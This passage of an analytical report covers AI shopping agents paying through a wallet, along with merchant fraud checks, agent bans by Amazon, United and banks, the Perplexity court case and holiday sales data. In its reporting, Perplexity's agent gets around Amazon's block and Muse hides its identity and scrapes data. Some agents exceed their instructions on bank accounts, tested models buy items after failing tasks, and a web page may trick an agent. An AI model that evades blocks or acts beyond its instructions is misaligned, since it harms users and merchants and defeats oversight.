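A shop could accept Nora's order by ignoring the device, location and behaviour whenever an order comes from ChatGPT. Her dot's score would then drop to 15. But the score of a thief who used a dot would also drop by 50 points, to 40, which the filter accepts. Wallet's own security checks make this harder for thieves but don't rule it out.

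To test what can happen when a shop's usual checks don't apply, Riskified placed a suspicious order through an agent checkout that used the earlier protocol. The order had a new fake email address, a wrong billing address, a VPN and a different delivery address, and it went through without an extra check, according to The Paypers' *Riskified webinar key takeaways*. When Riskified placed a second order on the same merchant's website, the merchant declined it and blocked the account. This was a single test by a company that sells fraud checks, and it didn't involve Wallet, but it shows why a shop shouldn't exempt agents from its filter altogether.

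Criminals can also use agents to work faster. PayPal warns that a thief who takes over an account could buy from several shops before its owner notices. The Paypers describes a worse case, in which a criminal hijacks an agent with access to someone's email, calendar and payment details and uses it to buy from dozens of shops. Wallet's approval step for each purchase is a good defence against this.

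Automated fraud appears to be growing. Forter recorded a 202 per cent rise in attempts in a year across the 400,000 businesses that use its services, eCommerceNews New Zealand reported in late 2025. Many of these attempts probably came from simple bots, not AI agents. Ravelin, which also sells fraud prevention, says most fraud involving agents is familiar, but some problems are new. For example, an honest customer may unknowingly use a malicious agent, or a web page may trick a legitimate one.

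When a filter lets fraud through, the shop often bears the loss even if the payment token was valid, as Riskified points out. It also pays for customer support and restocking. Too much fraud can make issuers more suspicious of the shop, so they decline more of its honest orders. Shops generally avoid the chargeback itself when a customer pays with Apple Pay or Google Pay, but it is unclear whether Wallet's security check gives them the same protection.

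Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report 2025* predicts that merchants and financial institutions will lose more money until the safeguards for agents improve. Mastercard tells shops to keep applying their normal risk checks to certified agents.

A shop can start by relaxing its fraud filter for cheap orders from verified ChatGPT agents. For a $1,000 espresso machine going to a new address, it could ask the customer to confirm the order before shipping it.

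## Whether a business should accept agents

The grinder shop blocked Nora's dot by accident, because its settings still included a forgotten rule against card thieves. Amazon and United Airlines block agents on purpose. Nora ends up without an order either way, but a deliberate block is a business decision, and somebody at the company should be able to explain what the company gains and loses by it.

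A business that refuses agents would also benefit from telling customers so. If Nora learns that the shop doesn't accept agents, she may buy the grinder there herself. If the page just fails to load, her dot will probably try another shop.

### What the business gives up and what it gains

A person shopping for a grinder also sees advertisements, matching mugs and perhaps an offer of a store credit card, but a dot just looks for the grinder and leaves. Advertising may also be worth less when agents do the shopping. In the mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built, a "Sponsored" label made the AI models slightly less likely to choose a product.

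The business may also lose its relationship with the customer. Aviation Week's *AI Airline Retailing Friend or Foe* describes the fear that agents will weaken airlines' influence over prices, add-ons and loyalty. It quotes a warning that many hotels gave up too much power to online travel agencies decades ago by relying on them for quick bookings.

Scraping is another worry, because an agent that reads 200 prices to find the best grinder could pass them on to a competitor. Agents can also raise support costs, for example when customers return items their agents chose by mistake. If nobody has settled who pays for an agent's mistake, the merchant may end up paying through a chargeback.

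In return, the business gets orders from people who would otherwise have bought elsewhere. Whether accepting agents is worth it depends largely on how many of their orders the business would not have received otherwise.

Suppose agents bring the grinder shop 100 orders and it earns $30 on each. Customers who visit the site themselves also buy mugs and filters, which earn the shop another $3 per order. If 20 of the 100 customers would otherwise have gone to a competitor, the shop gains 20 × $30 = $600. The other 80 would have bought from the shop anyway, so it loses the 80 × $3 = $240 it would have earned on mugs and filters. Overall, the shop earns $360 more. It would break even if about nine of the 100 customers were new.

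A large marketplace might earn $5 on an order and another $5 from advertising and add-ons when a person does the shopping. The 20 new customers would bring in $100, but the marketplace would lose $400 in advertising and add-ons from the other 80. It would need 50 new customers in 100 to break even, which is a lot for a company that most shoppers already use.

These numbers are invented, and they can change. If competitors start accepting agents, more of the marketplace's customers can send their dots elsewhere, and refusing agents costs the marketplace more.

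### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on September 20, 2026, after Meta declined Amazon's request to be removed from Muse, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed."

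Amazon complained that Meta never told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also alleged that Muse scrapes account data and bypasses the personalised parts of its pages, so that people see products that aren't based on their shopping history. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see passwords or payment methods, because it uses them from secure storage.

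OpenAI could answer some of these complaints more easily, because its agents can sign their requests and a Wallet payment doesn't need a card saved with Amazon. But Amazon would still lose the advertising and the personalised pages, so it would still have reason to refuse. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported in September that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

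Amazon also directs customers to its own assistant, Alexa, according to AI Founders. Its refusal is therefore more an attempt to keep AI shopping in-house than a rejection of it. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, likewise sees the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents buy things.

### United's ban

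United announced its policy on November 11. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that the airline updated its contract of carriage, its agreement with passengers, to stop unauthorised outside agents from booking, changing or servicing tickets. United also reserved the right to cancel any reservation that breaks the rule. *United Plans New Limits on AI Agents Using Its Travel Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that United gave no date for the changes, so it is unclear when the ban takes effect.

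United Airlines says agents pose security risks and could violate federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). Cross says the federal problem arises at check-in, where passengers have to confirm certain things themselves and can't legally leave this to an automated system. They probably have to confirm, among other things, that they know which dangerous goods they may not carry.

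That is a good reason to stop a dot from checking Nora in, but not to stop it from booking her seat, since she could check in herself on the day. Cross also reports that United's CEO, Scott Kirby, wants to avoid a new intermediary between the airline and its customers, and this commercial reason explains the ban on booking much better.

Steele notes that the policy also covers agents that go through travel agencies and aggregators. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, warns that the broad wording could also apply to tools that help people find flights they can book with miles.

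For Wallet users, the right to cancel is the most serious part. Nora could approve a United ticket with Face ID, pay for it and later lose the reservation because her dot made the booking. It is unclear whether she would get a full refund. She can let her dot compare flights on other sites, but she should book United flights herself.

### Why banks are a different case

Cohen (2026) reports in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* that Charles Schwab, a large US brokerage and bank, is blocking AI agents that try to log in to accounts on clients' behalf. JPMorgan Chase also keeps outside agents away from its customers' accounts. These companies are protecting savings and investments, so their decisions have little to do with whether a shop should let agents buy its products.

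The main problem is that a customer who gives an agent the login to a brokerage account may also give it the power to sell shares and transfer money. *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), also from EconoTimes, cites an Axios report that some agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify this.

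The scale was still small in October. Schwab's CEO, Rick Wurster, said the company was blocking dozens of attempts a week by AI agents to access customers' accounts, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026).

Schwab plans to let outside AI models connect through a controlled channel, where they can view balances and help with research but can't move money. This conditional admission avoids the password problem because Schwab decides what the connection can do.

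JPMorgan Chase illustrates the difference between account access and shopping. It refuses agents that log in with a customer's password, yet Wallet accepts Chase credit cards. With Nora's banking password, a dot could do far more damage than it could with a payment token for the $129.40 grinder she approved.

### Walmart's conditions and the Adyen survey

AI Founders reports that Walmart accepts agents but gives each one its own profile, an approval step and a spending limit. Separate profiles could let Walmart block one misbehaving agent without blocking the rest, and a spending limit would cap the loss from a mistake. It is unclear how high the limit is, who sets it and whether dots can already buy this way. If they can, a customer may have to approve the same order twice, once for Walmart and once for Wallet.

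Walmart has more to gain from agents than Amazon does. If an agent can't buy an air fryer on Amazon, Walmart is an obvious place to try next.

A survey by the payment provider Adyen gives some idea of what holds other large merchants back. AI Founders, citing Chris Jones of PSE Consulting, reports that more than 200 of them named five obstacles:

- competing protocols
- disorganised product data
- outdated systems
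- unclear liability
- the work of connecting agents on a large scale

Four of these obstacles are mainly problems for a company that wants to accept agents but struggles to do so. Only unclear liability is also a good reason to refuse, and lost advertising isn't on the list. But the survey was about obstacles and may not have included a question about whether merchants wanted to accept agents, so it doesn't show that Amazon's view is rare. Without the share of merchants that named each obstacle, it also doesn't show which one matters most.

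AI Founders argues that Wallet removes one of the five and leaves the other four to merchants. If that one is liability, the claim overstates what Wallet does, because an approval doesn't settle who pays for an agent's bad choice.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The most important US court case on shopping agents concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't allow this and put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025. Within 24 hours, according to Amazon's complaint, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the barrier (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*).

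Amazon sued that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation.

In March 2026, federal district judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's assistant off Amazon while the case continued. She found that Comet lacked Amazon's authorisation even if the user had given permission, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026).

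The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states including California, threw out the injunction on August 4. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and the user's browser fetches the pages from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions on where to click.
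3. Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's servers directly.
4. The CFAA is about access by a person, and an assistant is a tool, however advanced it is. So the user accesses Amazon, with the tool's help, and Perplexity doesn't.

The judges were also reluctant to interpret a criminal law broadly. If using Comet on Amazon counted as unauthorised access, ordinary users might be committing a crime. Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who had called the district court's decision "shockingly poor", writes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that the appeals court appears to have agreed.

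On September 10, the judges refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21, the day after it began blocking Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns step 3, because the ruling depends on that step.

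#### What the ruling leaves open for dots

A dot's requests to the grinder shop come from OpenAI's cloud, not Nora's laptop, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning doesn't clearly protect OpenAI. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that courts may reach a different result when an agent contacts a website's servers directly. OpenAI could reply that Nora is still the one using the cloud computer, much as she would be if she rented it herself.

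An older Ninth Circuit decision may fit dots better. Power Ventures let people manage several social networks in one place. In 2016, the court held it liable under the CFAA for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though its users had given it permission. A shop that has written to OpenAI to refuse its agents could argue that it is in Facebook's position.

The Perplexity ruling doesn't settle whether a user's permission is enough when the website's owner says no. The judges found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so they didn't need to decide whether it had authorisation.

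They also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray points to the data company hiQ, which won an appeal under the CFAA over copying public LinkedIn profiles but later lost on LinkedIn's contract terms. The case ended with a permanent ban and $500,000 in damages.

A contract claim over a dot would be less simple, because Nora agreed to the shop's terms and OpenAI may not have. The shop could close her account or cancel her order. It might also bring a claim against OpenAI for encouraging her to break the agreement. Wilson Sonsini lists such claims, and trespass on a company's computers, among the questions the court avoided.

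A business that wants to keep agents out shouldn't rely on the CFAA alone. Ropes & Gray recommends combining clear terms on AI access with technical barriers. Amazon's experience with Muse suggests that a block can work without a court order, but Comet's update shows that an agent's maker can try to get around the block.

### The customer's tool or a new middleman

Makers of agents argue that customers may choose how to shop, and that an agent is the tool they have chosen. When Amazon threatened legal action, Perplexity called the threat "bullying" and an attack on user choice, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Civil liberties groups, including the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. The court wrote in its opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer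 choice."

Amazon responds that an agent isn't only the customer's tool, because another company builds and runs it. Its spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In its request for a rehearing, Amazon also argued that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' unintended consequences, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

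Both descriptions can fit the same dot. If Nora sends it a link to a grinder and tells it to buy that one, it does little more than fill in a form for her, and a shop that refuses it mostly just makes her fill in the form herself. If she asks for "a good grinder" and the dot picks the shop, it takes over part of what a marketplace does, so a marketplace has much the same reason to object as a hotel that depends on a travel site.

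If OpenAI began charging shops or selling better placement, it would look a lot more like a delivery app, and the merchants' argument would be stronger.

Even so, a business doesn't have to accept an agent just because a customer chose to use it. Shops can require customers to leave large bags at the door, even though the bags belong to the customers. But a business that wants its customers to return would be wise to have a better reason for refusing their agents than a dislike of agents.

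### Three policies for three businesses

A business can refuse agents, admit them with conditions, or admit them freely, with only the fraud checks that every order goes through. The table shows the main effect of each policy.

| | Refuse | Admit with conditions | Admit freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Airline** | Keeps direct contact with travellers, but may lose them on routes with competitors | Agents can search and book, while travellers check in themselves | More bookings, but also more disputes over wrong dates and non-refundable fares |
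| **Large marketplace** | Protects advertising and personalised pages | Gains some orders and can shut out agents that misbehave | Risks losing advertising income on customers it already had |
| **Small shop** | Loses orders and protects little | Lowers the risk on expensive goods, but takes time to set up | Little work, with some risk of fraud and mistaken orders |

Accepting agents on certain conditions looks like the best policy for an airline. The airline could require an agent to identify itself and show the traveller the dates, bags and refund terms before payment. This would address United's concern about check-in and prevent some of the mistakes in the $5,000 holiday, but it would not satisfy an airline that mainly wants to avoid a middleman.

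An airline loses little business by refusing dots on a route where it is the only carrier. Where three airlines fly at similar prices, a dot that can't book United may book one of the others. United's ban will also be hard to enforce when a dot books through a travel agency, because United may see only the agency.

A large marketplace has the strongest case for refusing agents while most of its customers will still come back to shop for themselves. Amazon can probably refuse them for now without serious harm. A marketplace with a tenth of its customers has less advertising to protect and is easier for shoppers to replace, so it would do better to copy Walmart and accept them.

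Such a marketplace could test the decision by admitting verified agents in alternate weeks and comparing its total profit, including advertising, with the weeks when it blocks them. Counting agents' orders alone could overstate the benefit, because many of those customers might have bought something anyway. The test would need many orders to produce a clear result.

The grinder shop should accept Nora's dot. It sells no advertising, few people would notice if it disappeared from their options, and it needs only about nine new customers in every 100 agent orders to come out ahead. Its existing fraud filter and a phone call before it ships an unusually expensive order should be enough to start with, without a system of agent profiles.

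## What the 2026 holiday season shows about buying through agents

A shop that accepts dots may still get very few orders from them. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, citing the New York Times, that AI agents placed only $20 million of orders through Stripe from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, had forecast that AI would influence $75.8 billion of online sales that week, but influencing a sale is a broader measure than placing an order through Stripe.

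### Four ways to count the same purchase

Reports on AI shopping often mix up four measures:

- An **AI referral** is a visit to a shop by someone who clicked a link in an AI assistant's answer.
- An **AI-influenced sale** is a purchase in which AI played some part. Depending on who is counting, a recommendation on the shop's own website may be enough.
- An **order placed through an assistant** is one that the user makes without leaving the assistant, for example in a retailer's app inside ChatGPT.
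- An **agent-paid order** is one in which the agent goes through the checkout and enters the payment details, as a dot does with Wallet.

Suppose Nora asks ChatGPT about coffee grinders on Black Friday and clicks through to two shops. On Sunday she asks her dot to buy one of the grinders and approves the order. This counts as two referrals, one influenced sale, one order through an assistant and one agent-paid order. If she had bought the grinder herself on her second visit, only the two referrals and the influenced sale would count.

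The table shows how the count changes when she buys it in other ways.

| How Nora buys the grinder | AI referral | AI-influenced sale | Order through an assistant | Agent-paid order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks a link in ChatGPT and pays on the shop's website | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reads ChatGPT's advice, then types in the shop's address | No | Only if a survey asks her | No | No |
| Follows a recommendation from the shop's own AI | No | Often | No | No |
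| Orders and pays in a retailer's app inside ChatGPT | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sends her dot without clicking any links | Usually not | Yes, if the shop recognises the dot | Yes | Yes |

Even referral counts miss much of how people use chatbots to shop. GeekRadar points out in *Visits from AI tools to US shops more than doubled* (2026) that a shopper can spend half an hour asking a chatbot about monitors, and the shop has no record of it until she follows a link.

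### What Adobe counted

Americans spent $48.6 billion online in the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday, 9.9 per cent more than in 2025, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Adobe bases this on transactions at US online shops that use its analytics software. The total covers all online purchases, whether or not shoppers used AI.

Adobe's AI figures are counts of referrals. On Cyber Monday, referrals were 91 per cent higher than in 2025 and 1,373 per cent higher than in 2024. These figures imply that referrals grew almost eightfold between 2024 and 2025, so growth has since slowed a lot.

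Earlier reports gave higher growth rates. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) put the increase at more than 150 per cent, based on early Adobe data. AI traffic on Thanksgiving was about double the previous year's, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Next Web. These figures cover different days, so they don't show that interest in AI fell over the weekend.

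On Cyber Monday, people who came from an AI assistant were 72 per cent more likely to buy than other visitors and brought in 103 per cent more revenue per visit. *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026) reports that they had been 90 per cent more likely to buy in September. The gap may have narrowed because most other visitors also come to buy on Cyber Monday. The gap doesn't prove that AI persuades people to spend more, since somebody who has compared five grinders in a chat may be ready to pay before she reaches the shop.

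Adobe says paid search brought in 31.5 per cent of Cyber Monday revenue and social media 4.5 per cent. For AI, it gives growth rates and comparisons per visit, but not the share of revenue. If 2 per cent of all visits came from AI (an invented number), those visits would have produced about 4 per cent of revenue, or $620 million. People would have made nearly all of those payments themselves, rather than through an agent.

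Adobe has an interest in making these visitors look valuable. It sells retailers a system for reaching both "humans and AI agents".

### Salesforce's much wider measure

In a forecast published on November 19, Salesforce expected $357 billion of online sales worldwide from November 24 to 30, with AI and agents influencing 21 per cent of them, according to the Chinese news item *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (钛媒体, 2026). The headline of *Salesforce Data* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) calls the influenced sales "AI-Driven Sales", which sounds as if they wouldn't have happened without AI. *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (Hale, 2026) gives the $357 billion forecast for the whole week as the spending expected "this Black Friday".

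The forecast suggests that Salesforce defines "influenced" sales broadly. It expected these sales to grow by 13 per cent, although AI traffic to shops had grown by 104 per cent. If most of the $75.8 billion came from people using assistants such as ChatGPT, the forecast growth should be much higher. A large part probably comes from recommendations on shops' own websites, a practice much older than ChatGPT.

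After the week ended, Salesforce reported that one in five shoppers had started with AI and that brands with AI shopping agents had grown sales 69 per cent faster than traditional retailers, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026). These agents belong to the brands and help customers on the brands' own sites, so they aren't dots.

Before the season, Salesforce had said that sales at brands with such agents were growing seven times as fast as at other brands. If sales at other brands grew by 5 per cent, seven times as fast would mean 35 per cent, while 69 per cent faster would mean only about 8.5 per cent. The two claims may cover different periods and brands. Salesforce sells these agents, and the companies that buy them may be growing faster anyway.

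### Shopify and the card networks

Shopify's merchants sold $7.6 billion of goods on Black Friday, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). Shopify can count these sales directly because they go through its software. But the total includes every order, so it doesn't show how much agents bought, and it can rise simply because more merchants join. Shopify earns more when its merchants sell more, and it promotes AI shopping as a reason to use its platform.

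Mastercard's preliminary estimate is that US Black Friday sales grew 5.8 per cent, without adjusting for inflation. PYMNTS reported the figure, and Pirate's Cove's *Strange* (2026) quotes it. It comes from SpendingPulse, which estimates retail sales in shops and online, and is lower than Adobe's 11.1 per cent for the same day partly because Adobe counts only online sales. Mastercard also said AI helped shoppers find and compare products, but the 5.8 per cent figure doesn't measure how much difference this made. Mastercard is one of OpenAI's partners in Wallet, so it would like agents to pay by card.

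Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54 per cent of US adults in a Visa survey had used AI for a shopping task, but only 23 per cent trusted it to handle the payment. Visa also gave 15 shopping tasks to 22 AI models, and 42.8 per cent of the attempts failed, according to 凤凰网. In 54 per cent of the failed attempts, or about 23 per cent of all attempts, the model decided to buy something anyway. The test stopped before payment, and Visa sells controls meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

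### Forecasts and results

Few forecasts about AI shopping can be compared with a result that measures the same thing. The table includes a survey by the National Retail Federation, a trade group, reported in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026), and a later figure from *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026).

| What was at issue | Before | Afterwards | Can one compare them? |
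|---|---|---|---|
| US online sales on Cyber Monday (Adobe) | $15.1 billion, up 6.2% | $15.6 billion, up 9.5% | Yes |
| Sales growth at brands with shopping agents (Salesforce) | Seven times that of other brands | 69% faster | Only roughly |
| AI's part in holiday shopping (Salesforce) | Influences one in five orders | One in five shoppers starts with it | No, one counts orders and the other people |
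| Shoppers who use AI (Bisaha, Manic) | 59% planned to | More than half did | Only roughly, because the questions may differ |

The only clean comparison is Adobe's, and it concerns online shopping as a whole. Adobe was too cautious by about $500 million.

### How much agents bought

Stripe's $20 million is the best figure for purchases by agents, because it counts payments. Stripe processed $40 billion over the same days in 2025, and agents' share of that total would be about 0.05 per cent. Stripe's total has probably grown since then, which would make the real share a little lower. But Stripe also handles payments unrelated to shopping, such as companies' software bills, so agents' share of retail sales alone would be higher.

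Manic reports that agents placed about one Black Friday order in 6,150, or 0.016 per cent. This fits Stripe's figure fairly well. Forter found that the average agent order was 2.2 times as large as a direct purchase, so these orders would make up about 0.036 per cent of spending.

凤凰网 gives much higher figures, at 0.4 per cent of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2 per cent of their value, but it isn't clear who measured them. They imply that the average agent order is worth half as much as other orders, which is the opposite of what Forter found. They may include many small purchases of things that Forter's shops don't sell. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) says only that agents made less than 1 per cent of transactions, which is consistent with all these estimates.

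The numbers are probably small for several reasons. Most people don't trust AI to pay. In one test of 200 websites, about half of the large retailers and popular brands didn't let AI assistants complete a purchase. Agents also fail at shops that allow them to buy. Meta's Muse once spent 17 hours trying to buy windscreen wipers from AutoZone, then told its user to order them from Amazon.

Brian Stempeck, whose company Evertune tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth disappointing. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, replied in effect that the technology is three months old and that people who try it seem to come back. Tedeschi has a reason to be optimistic because Stripe earns money from these payments, but some of Stripe's data supports him.

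*AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents' spending rose by 95 per cent from the previous Friday, their purchases by 71 per cent and the number of people using them by 49 per cent. One in three of the Black Friday users was new to buying through agents. For every 100 users on the earlier Friday, there were therefore 149 on Black Friday, about 50 of them new, so the number of newcomers was about equal to the increase in users.

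Comparing Black Friday with the previous Friday overstates the effect, however, because people buy more of almost everything on Black Friday. Part of the effect may disappear in December, when Adobe expects discounts to peak at 10 to 15 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for electronics on Cyber Monday. The better test will be whether the newcomers use their agents again when there is no sale.

#### Why huge growth can mean so little

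Angelo (2026) reports in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* that Cheq, a company that verifies shopping agents, recorded a 100-fold rise in agent traffic. This rise is compatible with a share of 0.05 per cent.

Jarboe reports that AI orders at Shopify grew 15-fold, but without the starting number we can't tell what share of all orders they make up. If a shop receives a million orders a year and the number placed by agents rises from five to 500, agent orders have grown 100-fold, but people still place 99.95 per cent of orders.

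Fast growth matters if it continues. An agent share of 0.05 per cent would have to grow 200-fold to reach 10 per cent. That would take nearly eight years if the share doubled every year, but less than two and a half if it grew tenfold every year.

### What this means for Wallet

None of these figures is specific to Wallet. During the holiday weekend, Wallet was about two weeks old and still limited to ChatGPT Pro subscribers. Stripe's $20 million may include some Wallet purchases, but only those made at shops that use Stripe and that Stripe recognised as agent orders.

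In Forter's data, a rough measure of the competition, Muse placed 53 per cent of agent orders, according to The Agile Brand Guide. ChatGPT and all the other agents placed the remaining 47 per cent.

The number of Pro subscribers in the US limits how much people can have bought through Wallet. As a hypothetical example, if there were one million subscribers and a quarter of them each used their dot to place one $200 order over the weekend, Wallet would have handled $50 million. That is two and a half times what Stripe recorded for all agents, so the true figure was probably much lower.

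Muse's figures allow a more realistic guess. According to 凤凰网, Muse had more than 10 million users, about a quarter of them shopped with it, and the average order was about $200. Even if Muse had placed all $20 million of Stripe's agent orders, that would be 100,000 orders from 2.5 million shoppers, or one order for every 25 shoppers. At the same rate, the 250,000 Wallet users in the example would have placed 10,000 orders worth $2 million.

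This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Some Muse users may have paid in ways Stripe didn't record, which would make one in 25 too low. But Muse is free and had more time to attract shoppers, so the rate could also be too high for Wallet.

### How OpenAI could make money from it

OpenAI will probably start taking a cut of Wallet purchases eventually, since, as Constantin notes, Chaya Nayak's job there covers "monetization" as well as payments.

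The most obvious source of income is a commission from shops, like the 4 per cent that Shopify merchants paid for Instant Checkout. Meta is counting on transaction fees to help cover the cost of Muse, according to Landymore. OpenAI would find it harder to collect a commission through Wallet, because the shop receives an ordinary card payment and may have no contract with it.

OpenAI could instead ask the card companies for a share of their fees. US card issuers reportedly pay Apple about 0.15 per cent of the value of credit card purchases made with Apple Pay. Yang reports in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that the card networks are worried about Stripe's lead in payments by agents, so they may be willing to negotiate.

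Advertising is another possibility. Marketplace reports that agents are less susceptible to online ads made for people, so shops may prefer to pay for a place in ChatGPT's recommendations before the dot starts shopping. This would give the dot a reason to favour those shops over its user.

A small commission wouldn't earn OpenAI much at first. If people bought $1 billion of goods through Wallet in a year, 50 times what agents spent through Stripe over the holiday weekend, a 1 per cent commission would earn $10 million. OpenAI would get $1.29 from the sale of Nora's grinder, and would have to pay for the computing her dot used to find it. To earn $1 billion, OpenAI would need $100 billion of purchases, about twice what Americans spent online from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday.

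For now, Wallet is probably worth more to OpenAI as a reason to subscribe than as a source of commissions. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, as much as a 1 per cent commission on $24,000 of shopping.
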